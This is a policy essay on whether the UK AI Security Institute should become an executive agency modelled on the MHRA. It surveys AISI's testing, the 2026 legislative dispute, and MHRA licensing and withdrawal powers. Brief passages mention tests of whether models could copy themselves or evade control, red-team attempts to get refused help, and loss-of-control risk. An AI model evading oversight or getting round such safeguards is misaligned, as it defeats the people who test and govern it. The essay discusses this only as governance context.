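# The MHRA as an executive agency model for a UK frontier AI testing body

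## The AI Security Institute and the question of its legal form

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the part of the UK government that tests frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level available. It often tests them before release. It has no legal power to demand a model, require changes to one or keep one off the market, and ministers and MPs disagree about whether anyone in Britain should have such powers. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has similar powers over medicines and decides which ones companies may sell in the UK.

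### How the institute tests a model

In a pre-release test, the developer gives the AI Security Institute's staff access to a model, and the staff set it tasks. The institute lists among its research areas how much a model helps with a cyber attack, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, how reliably it behaves as its makers intend, and whether it could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. Written questions with marked answers are enough to test some of these. For others, the testers give the model software tools and a simulated computer network, tell it to break in, and record how far it gets. Two OpenAI tools recently broke the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). Testers also attack the safeguards by trying to get help that the model ought to refuse. They tell the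 developer what they found, and the developer decides what to do about it.

A test produces measurements, with no pass mark, and the measurements depend partly on the testers' budget. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheaper tests may underestimate what a model can do in a cyber attack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as the news service MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

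AISI also tests models after release, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, roughly matched the cyber capability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. This matters for any approval scheme because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

The institute's access to unreleased models depends on developers' goodwill, which has been uneven. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies agreed to pre-release testing. The following year, a committee of MPs reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models, and asked the next government to name any company that had refused (covered in Rowe, *MPs on AI*). Access then improved. By July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the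 institute at the time, had stated in its annual report that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers (DSIT 2026).

Two months later the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted. The episode complicates the arguments both for and against legislation. Britain had passed no AI testing law that could have provoked the request, so keeping testing voluntary did not protect access. But a British law would not bind the foreign government that applied the pressure.

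### Its place in government

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November of that year. Ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025 to signal a closer focus on crime and national security. In DSIT's *Letter AI Security Institute*, written that year, the science secretary still warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

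Throughout this period the institute had no legal existence of its own. Its website called it a directorate of DSIT, meaning a team of civil servants inside the department. DSIT (2026), a July 2026 statement on who answers for the department's spending, lists two executive agencies (the Met Office and the Intellectual Property Office) and a larger number of other public bodies. AISI is not among them. The department had been closing agencies. It absorbed Building Digital UK, which extends broadband coverage, in November 2025 and the UK Space Agency in April 2026. Turning AISI into an agency would therefore be the reverse of what its former department had recently been doing.

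That same month Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister and broke DSIT up. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, confirms that responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Two days later the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gave the exact destination as the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. (The institute's own website is a poor guide on this point. On 30 November the page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still placed it in the old department.)

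The institute now shares that office with the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which has no connection with the taskforce of 2023. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to the Prime Minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet. Its remit is to transform public services and unlock growth with AI, so the government's AI testers now work alongside the unit responsible for promoting AI's use. Jade Leung, formerly the institute's chief technology officer, became both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

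The move brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister, but neither July announcement gave it a separate status. The fact sheet did announce one new body that will work at arm's length from ministers, the OneGov Delivery Agency. It will run services such as civil service recruitment, pensions and the government's cars.

### Staff and money

In mid-2026 the institute reported annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing and more than £15 million for research grants. In October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) still referred to "over a hundred" technical experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting top technical people to government on lower salaries than private companies pay.

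On 24 October the Chancellor announced an additional £120 million for AISI to pay for testing, research and the development of technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury gave this as a total, not a yearly amount, so it is hard to compare with the £66 million annual budget. The new money would raise that budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

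### The dispute over legislation

Labour came to power in July 2024 and said in its first King's Speech that it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then science secretary, told a Financial Times conference that the bill would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. The bill never appeared, and in October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for ministers that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, and offered the institute no new powers.

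Pressure to legislate returned in 2026. In a Lords debate in June, one peer complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" to do the same for AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to the AI minister asking about the government's approach to regulation. The minister replied that the government was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration, but he did not promise a bill (Narayan, 2026).

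On 12 October Narayan went somewhat further. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in a speech at Imperial College London. He cited a precedent from 1833, when the state appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little without them. His own proposals were narrower. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services against AI risks, including loss of control, where an autonomous system evades human oversight. The government would also look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. These proposals mostly concern the places where AI does damage, and none would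 oblige a developer to hand over a model for testing.

Byrne's committee published its own answer on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work as "invaluable" but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation, the committee argued, cannot guarantee that the institute sees new models before release or that companies disclose incidents, and it settles nothing when officials and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee found ten gaps in the UK's arrangements:

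1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The state has no statutory power to get access to models.
3. Developers' safety claims lack independent verification.
4. Controls are too weak on how companies train models, contain them and use them internally before release.
5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release.
6. Developers need not report incidents.
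7. The state lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. The rules on liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee thought no single approach would be enough and suggested that the UK may need five together: targeted laws and regulation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models to cause harm, and international cooperation that includes a convention on AI safety. It also conceded its opponents' point that firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, build most of the leading models.

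On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and the transcript is in Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AI companies now use AI to build their next models, the directors wrote, and on the current course capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though they called themselves "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham added a figure of his own: the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He then set out four principles:

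- **Control.** People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and to intervene, at every level.
- **Transparency.** Developers should share what they know about risks and report incidents rapidly.
- **Independent verification.** Independent experts, possibly working inside the AI companies, should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks effectively.
- **AI for good.** Policy should seek the greatest benefit from AI while closing down the risks.

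Byrne told Burnham that his principles echoed much of the committee's report. The two overlap most clearly on incident reporting and verification. But Burnham offered the principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", to continue through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and he did not propose a bill alongside them.

A week later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, ruled out making independent testing before release a legal duty in Britain. In a BBC interview on 6 December, summarised by Constantin, he said that no single country could pass such a law on its own and that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it tried. Officials likewise fear that AISI could lose its early access to American systems. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds's position is compatible with the Prime Minister's third principle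 only if developers accept verification voluntarily or governments agree on it internationally, and the government has so far secured neither.

### Why the MHRA invites comparison

The MHRA regulates medicines, medical devices and blood components for transfusion. It is an executive agency of the health department, meaning a part of the department with its own chief executive, budget and accounts but no separate legal personality. A company normally needs a licence, called a marketing authorisation, before it can sell a medicine in the UK. Ministers hold the legal power to grant or refuse one, and MHRA officials exercise it for them. About 80% of the agency's income comes from fees from the companies it regulates. The comparison is attractive because the MHRA, like AISI, is a scientific body inside a government department, yet it can keep a product off the market. Medicines regulation already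 fills several of the ten gaps for drugs, including those on evidence before release, incident reporting and the power to stop.

Copying the MHRA model would involve two separate changes. Ministers would turn AISI from a directorate into an executive agency, which they can do without an Act of Parliament. Parliament would also pass a law giving someone power over AI models. Reynolds rejected the second change. Without such a law, AISI would still have to ask for access to every model it tests, even as an agency.

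None of the proposals described above would make AISI an executive agency like the MHRA. Kyle's promise of an arm's-length body came closest, but it lapsed with the bill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would have the institute rely less on pre-release access and focus more on research and support for private testing firms, which the UK's national accreditation body could certify.

Whether the pattern would work for AI has to be asked of each part of the MHRA separately:

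- Would agency status give AI testers enough distance from ministers, particularly ministers who want growth from AI?
- Can a system of approval, testing and withdrawal that grew up around medicines cope with models that developers keep changing and, in some cases, release for anyone to copy?
- Could fees pay for the work when only a handful of companies build frontier models?
- The MHRA lost staff and made late decisions from 2021. Would an AI regulator that competes with the AI companies for the same specialists do any better?
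- The Cumberlege review, an independent inquiry that reported in 2020, examined how the health system had responded to patients harmed by two medicines and a type of surgical mesh. Would an AI regulator repeat the failures it found, and would the MHRA's later reforms prevent them?
- Can a regulator stay independent when industry pays most of its costs and the government expects it to support growth?
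- Should the people who test AI models also decide whether companies may release them?

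## What it means to be an executive agency

The MHRA is part of the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), and a published framework agreement divides responsibilities between them. In the current version, DHSC (2024) states that the MHRA performs functions that legislation gives to the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister for health. The MHRA has no separate legal personality, so the department is the public authority in law for freedom of information requests sent to the MHRA. For the same reason, the department is the legal controller of the MHRA's data, and the MHRA's staff are departmental civil servants.

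The agreement confers no legal powers. The MHRA could not sue the department for breaking it, because in law they are the same body. They are due to review it by March 2027 and should review it at least every three years, although the previous published version, DHSC (2016), was in place for eight years.

The agency idea dates from 1988, when the Efficiency Unit, a small team advising Margaret Thatcher, published a report known as Next Steps. It argued that most civil servants delivered services, but the people at the top of departments cared mainly about policy and managed those services badly. It proposed handing services to agencies, each under a chief executive with targets and some freedom over staff and money, while ministers kept control of policy. The MHRA followed in 2003, when ministers merged two earlier agencies, one for medicines and one for devices. Next Steps was meant to improve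 management rather than to protect regulators from ministers, and agency status still offers little such protection.

### The chain of control

The Secretary of State appoints the MHRA's chair and non-executive directors and can remove them for misbehaviour or for failing to do the job. The Secretary of State also appoints the members of the Commission on Human Medicines (CHM), the committee of outside experts that advises on the safety, quality and efficacy of medicines. The department's Permanent Secretary, its most senior civil servant, appoints the MHRA's chief executive after an open competition and after consulting the minister and the chair.

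The board has less power than a company's board. It advises and scrutinises, but its non-executives have no authority to make decisions, and the chief executive makes the final ones. If the board wants a transaction that the chief executive considers improper or wasteful, the chief executive should refuse. A minister who sides with the board can then order the chief executive to go ahead.

The agreement is unclear about who approves the MHRA's plans. In one section, DHSC lists "setting objectives for the agency through approval of the corporate and business plans" among the minister's responsibilities. According to a later section, the plans "do not require ministerial approval under current arrangements" and go instead to the senior departmental sponsor, the official who manages the relationship with the MHRA. The later section is more specific and probably describes what happens. Either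 way, someone in the department has to approve the plans.

The chief executive is the MHRA's accounting officer and is personally responsible for how it spends public money. The Permanent Secretary assigns that role and is the principal accounting officer for the whole department, whose accounts have included the MHRA's since the agency's trading fund ended in 2022. When the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, summons the chief executive, the Permanent Secretary normally appears too. The Secretary of State answers to Parliament for the MHRA's functions and performance.

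Legal responsibility for the MHRA's decisions also rests with the Secretary of State. The agreement does not name the defendant when a company challenges a refused licence, but its reporting arrangements suggest it would be the Secretary of State. Government lawyers send the department a monthly report on litigation that carries significant legal or reputational risk to the Secretary of State. The report covers judicial reviews, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully.

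If ministers think the MHRA is failing, they may require it to take particular steps and, if it does not, arrange for another body to help do the work. The MHRA and the department first try to resolve disputes informally, then refer them up through the department's officials. At the last stage, a non-executive member of the department's board mediates and reaches an outcome in consultation with the Secretary of State, without an outside referee.

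### Where the power to block a medicine comes from

The framework agreement does not let the MHRA stop a company selling a product. For medicines, that power comes from *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*. Regulation 46 forbids anyone to sell or supply an unauthorised medicine, or to offer to do so. Regulation 6, *The licensing authority and the Ministers* (2022), makes "the licensing authority" responsible for granting, varying, suspending and revoking licences. It defines that authority as "either or both of the Ministers", meaning the Secretary of State and Northern Ireland's health minister, without mentioning the MHRA.

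Regulation 46 already bans the sale of unlicensed medicines, so the licensing authority can keep a new one off the market by not granting it a licence. AI law has no equivalent ban, so a developer may release a model in Britain unless some other law forbids it.

MHRA officials can use a minister's power because of a principle that the Court of Appeal set out in 1943 in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works*. Ministers cannot personally take the thousands of decisions that legislation assigns to them, so their officials take most of them. Each official's decision counts in law as the minister's own, and the minister answers for it in Parliament. DHSC describes medicines licensing in the same way, with the licensing authority being the two ministers or "officials of the agency acting on their behalf". If the MHRA lost its agency status, the same officials could therefore refuse the same licences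 from an ordinary directorate of the department.

The agreement also describes the MHRA as "an independent regulator" with "operational autonomy in its regulatory decisions", but this autonomy is a working convention. A health secretary who insisted on deciding a licence application personally would breach the convention, but the law gives the health secretary the power to do so. Legislation gives companies firmer protection against decisions made for improper reasons, because it requires the licensing authority to judge a medicine on its quality, safety and efficacy. A court could therefore overturn a refusal that a minister had made to please a foreign government or win an election.

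### Two cases in which ministers were involved

In November 2020 Matt Hancock, then health secretary, formally asked the MHRA to assess the Covid-19 vaccine developed by Pfizer and BioNTech. The vaccine did not yet have a marketing authorisation, but regulation 174 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* offered a faster route. It lets the licensing authority temporarily allow the supply of an unlicensed medicine in response to, among other things, the spread of a disease. The CHM reviewed the evidence and advised the MHRA, which then recommended authorisation. On 2 December the government announced that it had accepted the recommendation. The legal decision belonged to ministers, as the licensing authority.

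Ministers badly wanted a vaccine and the MHRA recommended one, so the case does not show what would have happened had they disagreed. It did show that the MHRA's chief executive could contradict a minister in public. Hancock credited Brexit for the speed of the approval, but the same day June Raine, then chief executive, explained that the MHRA had used a provision of European law that still applied in Britain until the end of the year. The current agreement allows the MHRA to state publicly its own scientific judgement of the evidence on regulatory matters.

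The 2024 restrictions on puberty blockers were introduced differently. These drugs suppress sex hormones, and doctors use them for several conditions, including prostate cancer and puberty that starts too early. In April 2024 the paediatrician Hilary Cass, in a review for NHS England, found only weak evidence for giving them to young people with gender dysphoria (distress from a mismatch between a person's sex and their sense of gender). On 29 May, the day before Parliament dissolved for a general election, the government made an emergency order restricting private supply to under-18s, mainly by stopping new patients from starting the drugs for gender dysphoria.

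The health secretary, Victoria Atkins, used section 62 of the Medicines Act 1968, which lets ministers prohibit the sale or supply of a medicine in the interests of safety. She did not need the licensing system for this, and the drugs kept their marketing authorisations. *Amendments to existing law*, a schedule to the 2012 Regulations, gives "the Ministers" in the 1968 Act the same meaning as in regulation 6. Ministers must normally consult the expert committee first, but they may skip that step if they think an immediate order is essential to avoid serious danger to health, and they did so in May. The campaign group TransActual challenged the order in a claim against the Secretary of State, and the High Court dismissed the claim in July.

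Wes Streeting, who became health secretary after the election, renewed the emergency order and obtained the CHM's advice. The commission found an unacceptable safety risk in the way clinicians were prescribing the drugs to children and recommended indefinite restrictions, which Streeting imposed in December. Although ministers had the commission's formal advice only when they made the indefinite order, both that order and the first were legally their own decisions.

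Ministers did not overrule an MHRA recommendation or change its scientific findings in either case, which is some evidence that the convention works. But there are only two cases, and both ended with the result ministers wanted. The puberty blocker orders also show that ministers can restrict a medicine despite the MHRA's independence in licensing. They have a separate power to do so, and in an emergency they can use it before the experts have formally advised.

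### More distant forms

Parliament can give a regulator more independence from ministers than an executive agency has. A non-ministerial department, such as the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), is part of central government and employs civil servants, but no minister runs it and it holds its own statutory powers. A statutory corporation, such as the communications regulator Ofcom, is more independent still. It is a legal person created by an Act, its staff are not civil servants, and anyone challenging its decisions sues it by name. To intervene in a decision by either kind of body, a minister usually has to change the law or find a specific power to do so. Ministers still influence both through budgets and appointments. In January 2025, for example, the government replaced the CMA's chair because it wanted the authority to pay more attention to growth.

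### What agency status would do for AI testing

Ministers could make AISI an executive agency quickly because they wouldn't need an Act. They would need agreement within government, a framework document and a chief executive with the duties of an accounting officer. Ministers replaced Public Health England, an executive agency of the health department, without an Act. They announced its closure in August 2020, and in April 2021 they launched the UK Health Security Agency, which took over much of its work. Ministers could just as easily close an AI agency whose results they found inconvenient, or absorb it into its department as they absorbed the UK Space Agency this year.

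Powers to demand a model or block its release would still require legislation. In October the government sought some powers of this kind, a week after its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had spoken only of exploring changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment tabled on 19 October as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and sanction those that refuse. A developer could come within the bill's scope as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company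 used its model.

Smith opposes the clause, and much will depend on the secondary legislation. Even on the wide reading, the clause works through the essential services the bill protects. It is not a general ban on releasing untested models, so the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, could rule out a legal duty of pre-release testing in December without contradicting it. Ministers would also hold the discretion, as they do for medicines.

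Parliament could go further and copy the medicines licensing system for AI. An Act would forbid companies to release a frontier model without authorisation and would name a Secretary of State as the licensing authority. AISI, by then an executive agency, would test each model and make the licensing decision in the minister's name. If AISI's staff refused to authorise a model, the refusal would legally be the minister's decision. A developer challenging the refusal would take the minister to court, and MPs would question the minister about it in the Commons.

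The law can give powers directly to the head of an executive agency. The Intellectual Property Office is also an executive agency, but the Patents Act 1977 gives the power to grant patents to the comptroller, the official who runs the office. An AI Act could likewise give the power over releases to the head of the AI agency. The agency would remain part of its department, but a named official would make the decision, applying criteria set by Parliament. This would depart from the MHRA model in the respect that matters most for independence, without requiring a new corporation.

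One good reason to keep AI testers inside government is access to intelligence. Until this summer the interim director of AISI was Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The government is now working with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, to plan its response to serious incidents involving AI agents. An outside body could also receive secret material, but it would have to negotiate arrangements that a team inside government largely has already.

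Democratic accountability is a stronger reason. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee believes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. This argument has more force for AI than for most medicines. A medicines regulator mainly weighs benefits and harms to the same patients. Someone deciding whether to release a powerful model has to weigh the benefits to its users against risks to people who may never use it, and there is no technical formula for doing so. A minister whom voters can remove has a better claim to make that judgement than an official. Parliament could also make it in advance by writing the acceptable level of risk into law and leaving officials to apply it.

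The same closeness exposes the decision to pressure from abroad. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's written statement to Parliament on 12 October, describes how the government kept AISI's access to unreleased models. It worked with the AI companies and the US government at a gathering of developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, and at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. By the time of the statement, AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An arm's-length regulator would have struggled to conduct that diplomacy alone, so closeness to ministers helped in this case.

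Executive agency status would help less once Britain could block a model. An American official who wanted a model cleared would know which minister to call, and the minister could not truthfully say that the decision belonged to somebody else, as they could under an arrangement like the comptroller's. Companies would also have leverage, since they can hold a product back from Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. A minister whose job included spreading the use of AI would find it hard to ignore a threat to delay or withhold more.

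### Which department should host it

The health department, which hosts the MHRA, has a stake in the agency's decisions. It pays for medicines through the NHS and wants promising new ones to reach patients quickly. But its main purpose is people's health, and its Secretary of State takes the blame if a licensed medicine turns out to be dangerous. The minister therefore has a reason to want a careful regulator, even when caution delays new medicines.

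AISI's current host, the Cabinet Office, has a different mix of duties. In July it took over AISI, AI strategy and public sector AI adoption, along with the lead on getting the Civil Service to use AI. The Cabinet Office says the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo. Narayan is also the minister who reports to Parliament on AISI's work. If he held the licensing power, he could end up refusing to authorise a model that his own Taskforce was urging departments to use.

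Some ordinary clauses in the MHRA's framework agreement would cause trouble for an AI testing body in the Cabinet Office. DHSC expects the MHRA to support the strategic aims of the department and the wider government, and expects its chair to ensure that its policies support the minister's. Those aims at least include patient safety in a health department, but in the Cabinet Office the same wording would commit the testers to supporting the spread of AI. The agreement also gives DHSC access to all the MHRA's records and staff "for any purpose". A similar clause would open AISI's confidential information about unreleased models to a department that helps the rest of government decide which AI products to adopt, and developers could reasonably object.

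The other candidate departments also have drawbacks. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade exists largely to promote growth. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport is responsible for online safety, but it also runs the Government Digital Service, which modernises public services. The Home Office would probably have the least conflict of interest, because it has no comparable brief to promote AI. It also works closely with the security services, but its concern with crime and terrorism might lead it to give research on loss of control a lower priority.

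Moving AISI would also make it less close to the Prime Minister, and that closeness is the main advantage of its current location. If it stays, the Cabinet Office could at least give responsibility for AISI to a minister who has no part in the Taskforce. That would not require legislation, but the next Prime Minister could quickly reverse it. A lasting separation would have to be written into the Act that created the licensing power. The Act would need to make a named official the decision-maker and limit who else in the department could see what developers had handed over.

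## How the MHRA approves, tests and withdraws products

The MHRA authorises trials of medicines in people, decides whether a medicine can go on sale, inspects the factories that make it, collects reports of side effects and can order it off the market. For most of this work, its staff read evidence produced by the company, and they test only a few kinds of product themselves, mainly vaccines and medicines made from human blood. Medical devices follow a separate route, in which other organisations do most of the assessment.

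### From the first trial to a licence

Suppose a company has developed a heart failure tablet containing a substance never before licensed in the UK. Laboratory and animal studies look promising. To test it on people in Britain, the company needs approval from both the MHRA and a research ethics committee. MHRA assessors read the trial plan and the earlier results and judge whether the risk to participants is acceptable. The agency's target is a median decision time of 30 days. Between April and June 2026 the median was 29 days, though the slowest decision took 70, according to the MHRA's *Quarter 1 2026-27* (2026).

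The first trial might involve a few dozen people and the last ones several thousand, with some patients taking the tablet and others a placebo or an existing treatment. Before each of the later trials, the company names the trial's endpoint, which is the measure it will use to decide whether the tablet works, such as how many patients die or go into hospital within two years. Naming the endpoint in advance stops the company from choosing whichever measure makes the tablet look best once the results are in.

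If the trials succeed, the company sends the MHRA a dossier in a standard international format. It describes how the company makes the tablet and reports the laboratory, animal and human studies. MHRA assessors use the dossier to judge quality (whether each batch contains what it should), safety, and efficacy (whether the tablet works for the use named in the application). They check the company's methods and reasoning but do not repeat its trials.

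Under *Part 5 Marketing authorisations* (2014) of the 2012 Regulations, the licensing authority must take all reasonable steps to decide within 210 days. The clock stops while the company is answering questions. For a new substance, the MHRA's *National assessment procedure for medicines* divides the time like this:

1. **By day 90**, assessors finish their first review and send the company a single list of questions. Some may be "major objections", meaning problems that would rule out a licence. The company has six months to reply.
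2. **By day 150**, assessors have reviewed the answers. If they are satisfied, they move to final checks. If minor problems remain, they send a second list, and the company has three months to reply.
3. **If a major objection remains**, the MHRA consults the CHM. When the commission provisionally thinks it may be unable to recommend a licence, it writes to the company with its reasons. The company has 28 days to say whether it will respond in writing or in person, and a further six months to do so.
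4. **By day 210**, the MHRA grants or refuses the licence.

Unless the company has missed a deadline for answering questions, the MHRA refuses a licence only after receiving the CHM's final advice. The company can then ask for a review.

From April to June 2026, the MHRA took a median of 162 days to license new substances, with a range of 157 to 167. Those figures exclude time when the clock was stopped, so companies may have waited much longer. Two rounds of questions can add nine months if the company uses all the time allowed. The agency reported deciding every national application on time, having recovered from the serious delays of 2021 to 2024. *MHRA touts uptick in approvals in 2025-2026 annual report* (Al-Faruque, 2026) notes that the agency approved 921 medicines in 2025–26, of which only 39 were new drugs.

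Medicines that a trusted foreign regulator has already approved can take a shorter route, in which MHRA assessors rely on that regulator's work where they can. The target is a median of 60 days, or 110 for more complicated applications. The medians from April to June were 57 and 104 days.

The letter granting a licence lists the date it expires and any conditions, such as running another safety study. The MHRA can grant a conditional licence if the evidence is promising but incomplete and patients badly need the medicine. This licence lasts a year at a time and requires the company to supply the missing evidence. For a new substance, the MHRA publishes its assessment within 30 days, after removing confidential material. It also publishes its assessment when it refuses a licence, but a company that expects a refusal can avoid publication by withdrawing its application first.

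Inspectors check this paperwork by visiting factories, trial sites and company safety departments, in Britain and abroad, and comparing what they find with what the company has told the assessors. A British factory also needs its own manufacturing licence. These licences took a median of 34 days from April to June, against a target of 90. The licensing authority can revoke a medicine's licence solely because the company's application contained incorrect information.

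### What the MHRA tests itself

The heart tablet could go on sale without any MHRA scientist having tested it in a laboratory, but a vaccine normally could not. Vaccines and blood products come from living cells or human blood, and manufacturers cannot control their production as closely as a chemical process, so two batches from the same factory may differ in ways that matter to patients.

The MHRA tests biological medicines at its laboratory in Hertfordshire, the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC). Most batches of these medicines need a certificate before they can go on sale in Great Britain, according to NIBSC's guidance for manufacturers. The manufacturer sends NIBSC samples of the batch and a record of how it was made and tested. NIBSC checks the record, runs its own tests, and issues a certificate if the batch meets the standards in the licence. NIBSC's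 *Control Testing of Biological Medicines* describes this as an independent check that follows the licensing decision. The check does not reassess whether the medicine works.

In 2024–25 the MHRA tested more than 1,300 batches of vaccines and blood products. It also tested more than 3,400 plasma pools, which are mixed donations used to make blood products. The laboratory ran three to five tests on each batch of Covid-19 vaccine and had certified over 360 batches when the MHRA answered a freedom of information request in 2024. Failures seem to be rare. By March 2022 two batches of a Covid-19 vaccine had each failed a test, according to the MHRA's *FOI 22/554* (2022). The manufacturer withdrew both requests for certificates, so the laboratory never formally rejected a batch.

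The work is faster than licensing. According to MHRA figures for September 2026, the median time was two days for vaccines, against a target of 43, and six days for blood products, against a target of 15. Counting starts only when the laboratory has received everything it needs. Staff can probably do some of the testing before then, so the medians are a poor guide to how long the tests take.

### After a medicine goes on sale

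Even a large trial will miss some harms, because a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 may not appear in a trial of 3,000 people. Once the heart tablet is on sale, the company must report serious suspected reactions to the MHRA and regularly review the tablet's safety. Patients and clinicians can also send reports through the Yellow Card scheme, and MHRA staff look for patterns in them. The Cumberlege review found serious failures in how the health system, including the regulator, had acted on such warnings.

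The company also needs the MHRA's agreement to most changes. The MHRA's *Variations to marketing authorisations* (2025) sets out the classes of change. The company can make the most trivial changes (Type IA) before notifying the agency. For slightly larger changes (Type IB), it must notify the agency and wait before making them. A major change (Type II), such as a new use for the tablet, needs a full assessment. From April to June, the median time for national applications was 15 days for Type IB and 56 days for Type II, though one safety-related Type II change took 248 days.

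The licensing authority can change, suspend or revoke a licence if it thinks the medicine is harmful, does not work, or carries risks greater than its benefits, or if the company has broken a condition of the licence. It can suspend sale and use of the product immediately, either entirely or for particular batches. After that, knowingly selling the suspended product is unlawful. The authority can then require the company to take all reasonably practicable steps to warn pharmacists, doctors and patients and to recover the stock. In exceptional circumstances, it can let patients who already take the medicine continue temporarily.

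In March 2023 the MHRA withdrew cough medicines containing pholcodine, which people had taken for decades. Research had linked the drug to severe allergic reactions in patients who later had a general anaesthetic. A trial of a cough medicine would have been very unlikely to find this, because patients might not have an anaesthetic until months after taking it. The case shows why a regulator needs the power to withdraw a product for as long as it is in use.

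### Medical devices and approved bodies

The MHRA does not license medical devices, which range from bandages to pacemakers and include some software. The law sorts them by risk. For most devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, the manufacturer itself declares that the product meets the legal requirements and registers it with the MHRA. For moderate- and high-risk devices, the manufacturer hires an approved body, usually a private company, to audit its quality controls and examine its technical and clinical evidence. The approved body issues a certificate if the product passes. Great Britain also accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark.

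The MHRA decides which organisations can act as approved bodies, audits them, and can restrict or remove their status. It deals directly with manufacturers over clinical investigations, the device equivalent of medicine trials. From April to June, it took a median of 58 days to decide on new investigations, against a target of 60. It also deals directly with manufacturers when a device in use causes harm, and can order them to stop supplying it.

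Approved bodies let a fairly small regulator cover a huge number of products, but a firm chosen and paid by the manufacturer makes the detailed judgement, and most Class I devices get no outside assessment. Many manufacturers of AI-enabled software put their own products in Class I, which leaves the authorities with a limited understanding of the risks, according to the National Commission findings in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Other software falls outside the rules entirely, because whether a product counts as a device depends on what the manufacturer intends it for. A tool that only transcribes consultations and drafts letters may not qualify, and a general-purpose chatbot does not qualify merely because patients ask it about their symptoms.

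### Products that change after approval

A pill's formula stays the same until the company applies to change it, but manufacturers of AI devices may need to retrain or adjust them often, sometimes just to keep them accurate as patients and hospital equipment change. Under the current device rules, even a limited change can trigger a new assessment.

One remedy is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer sets out the changes it expects to make, the limits of those changes and how it will test each one. The manufacturer can then make them without a full reassessment. The MHRA supports such plans, although UK device law does not yet formally provide for them.

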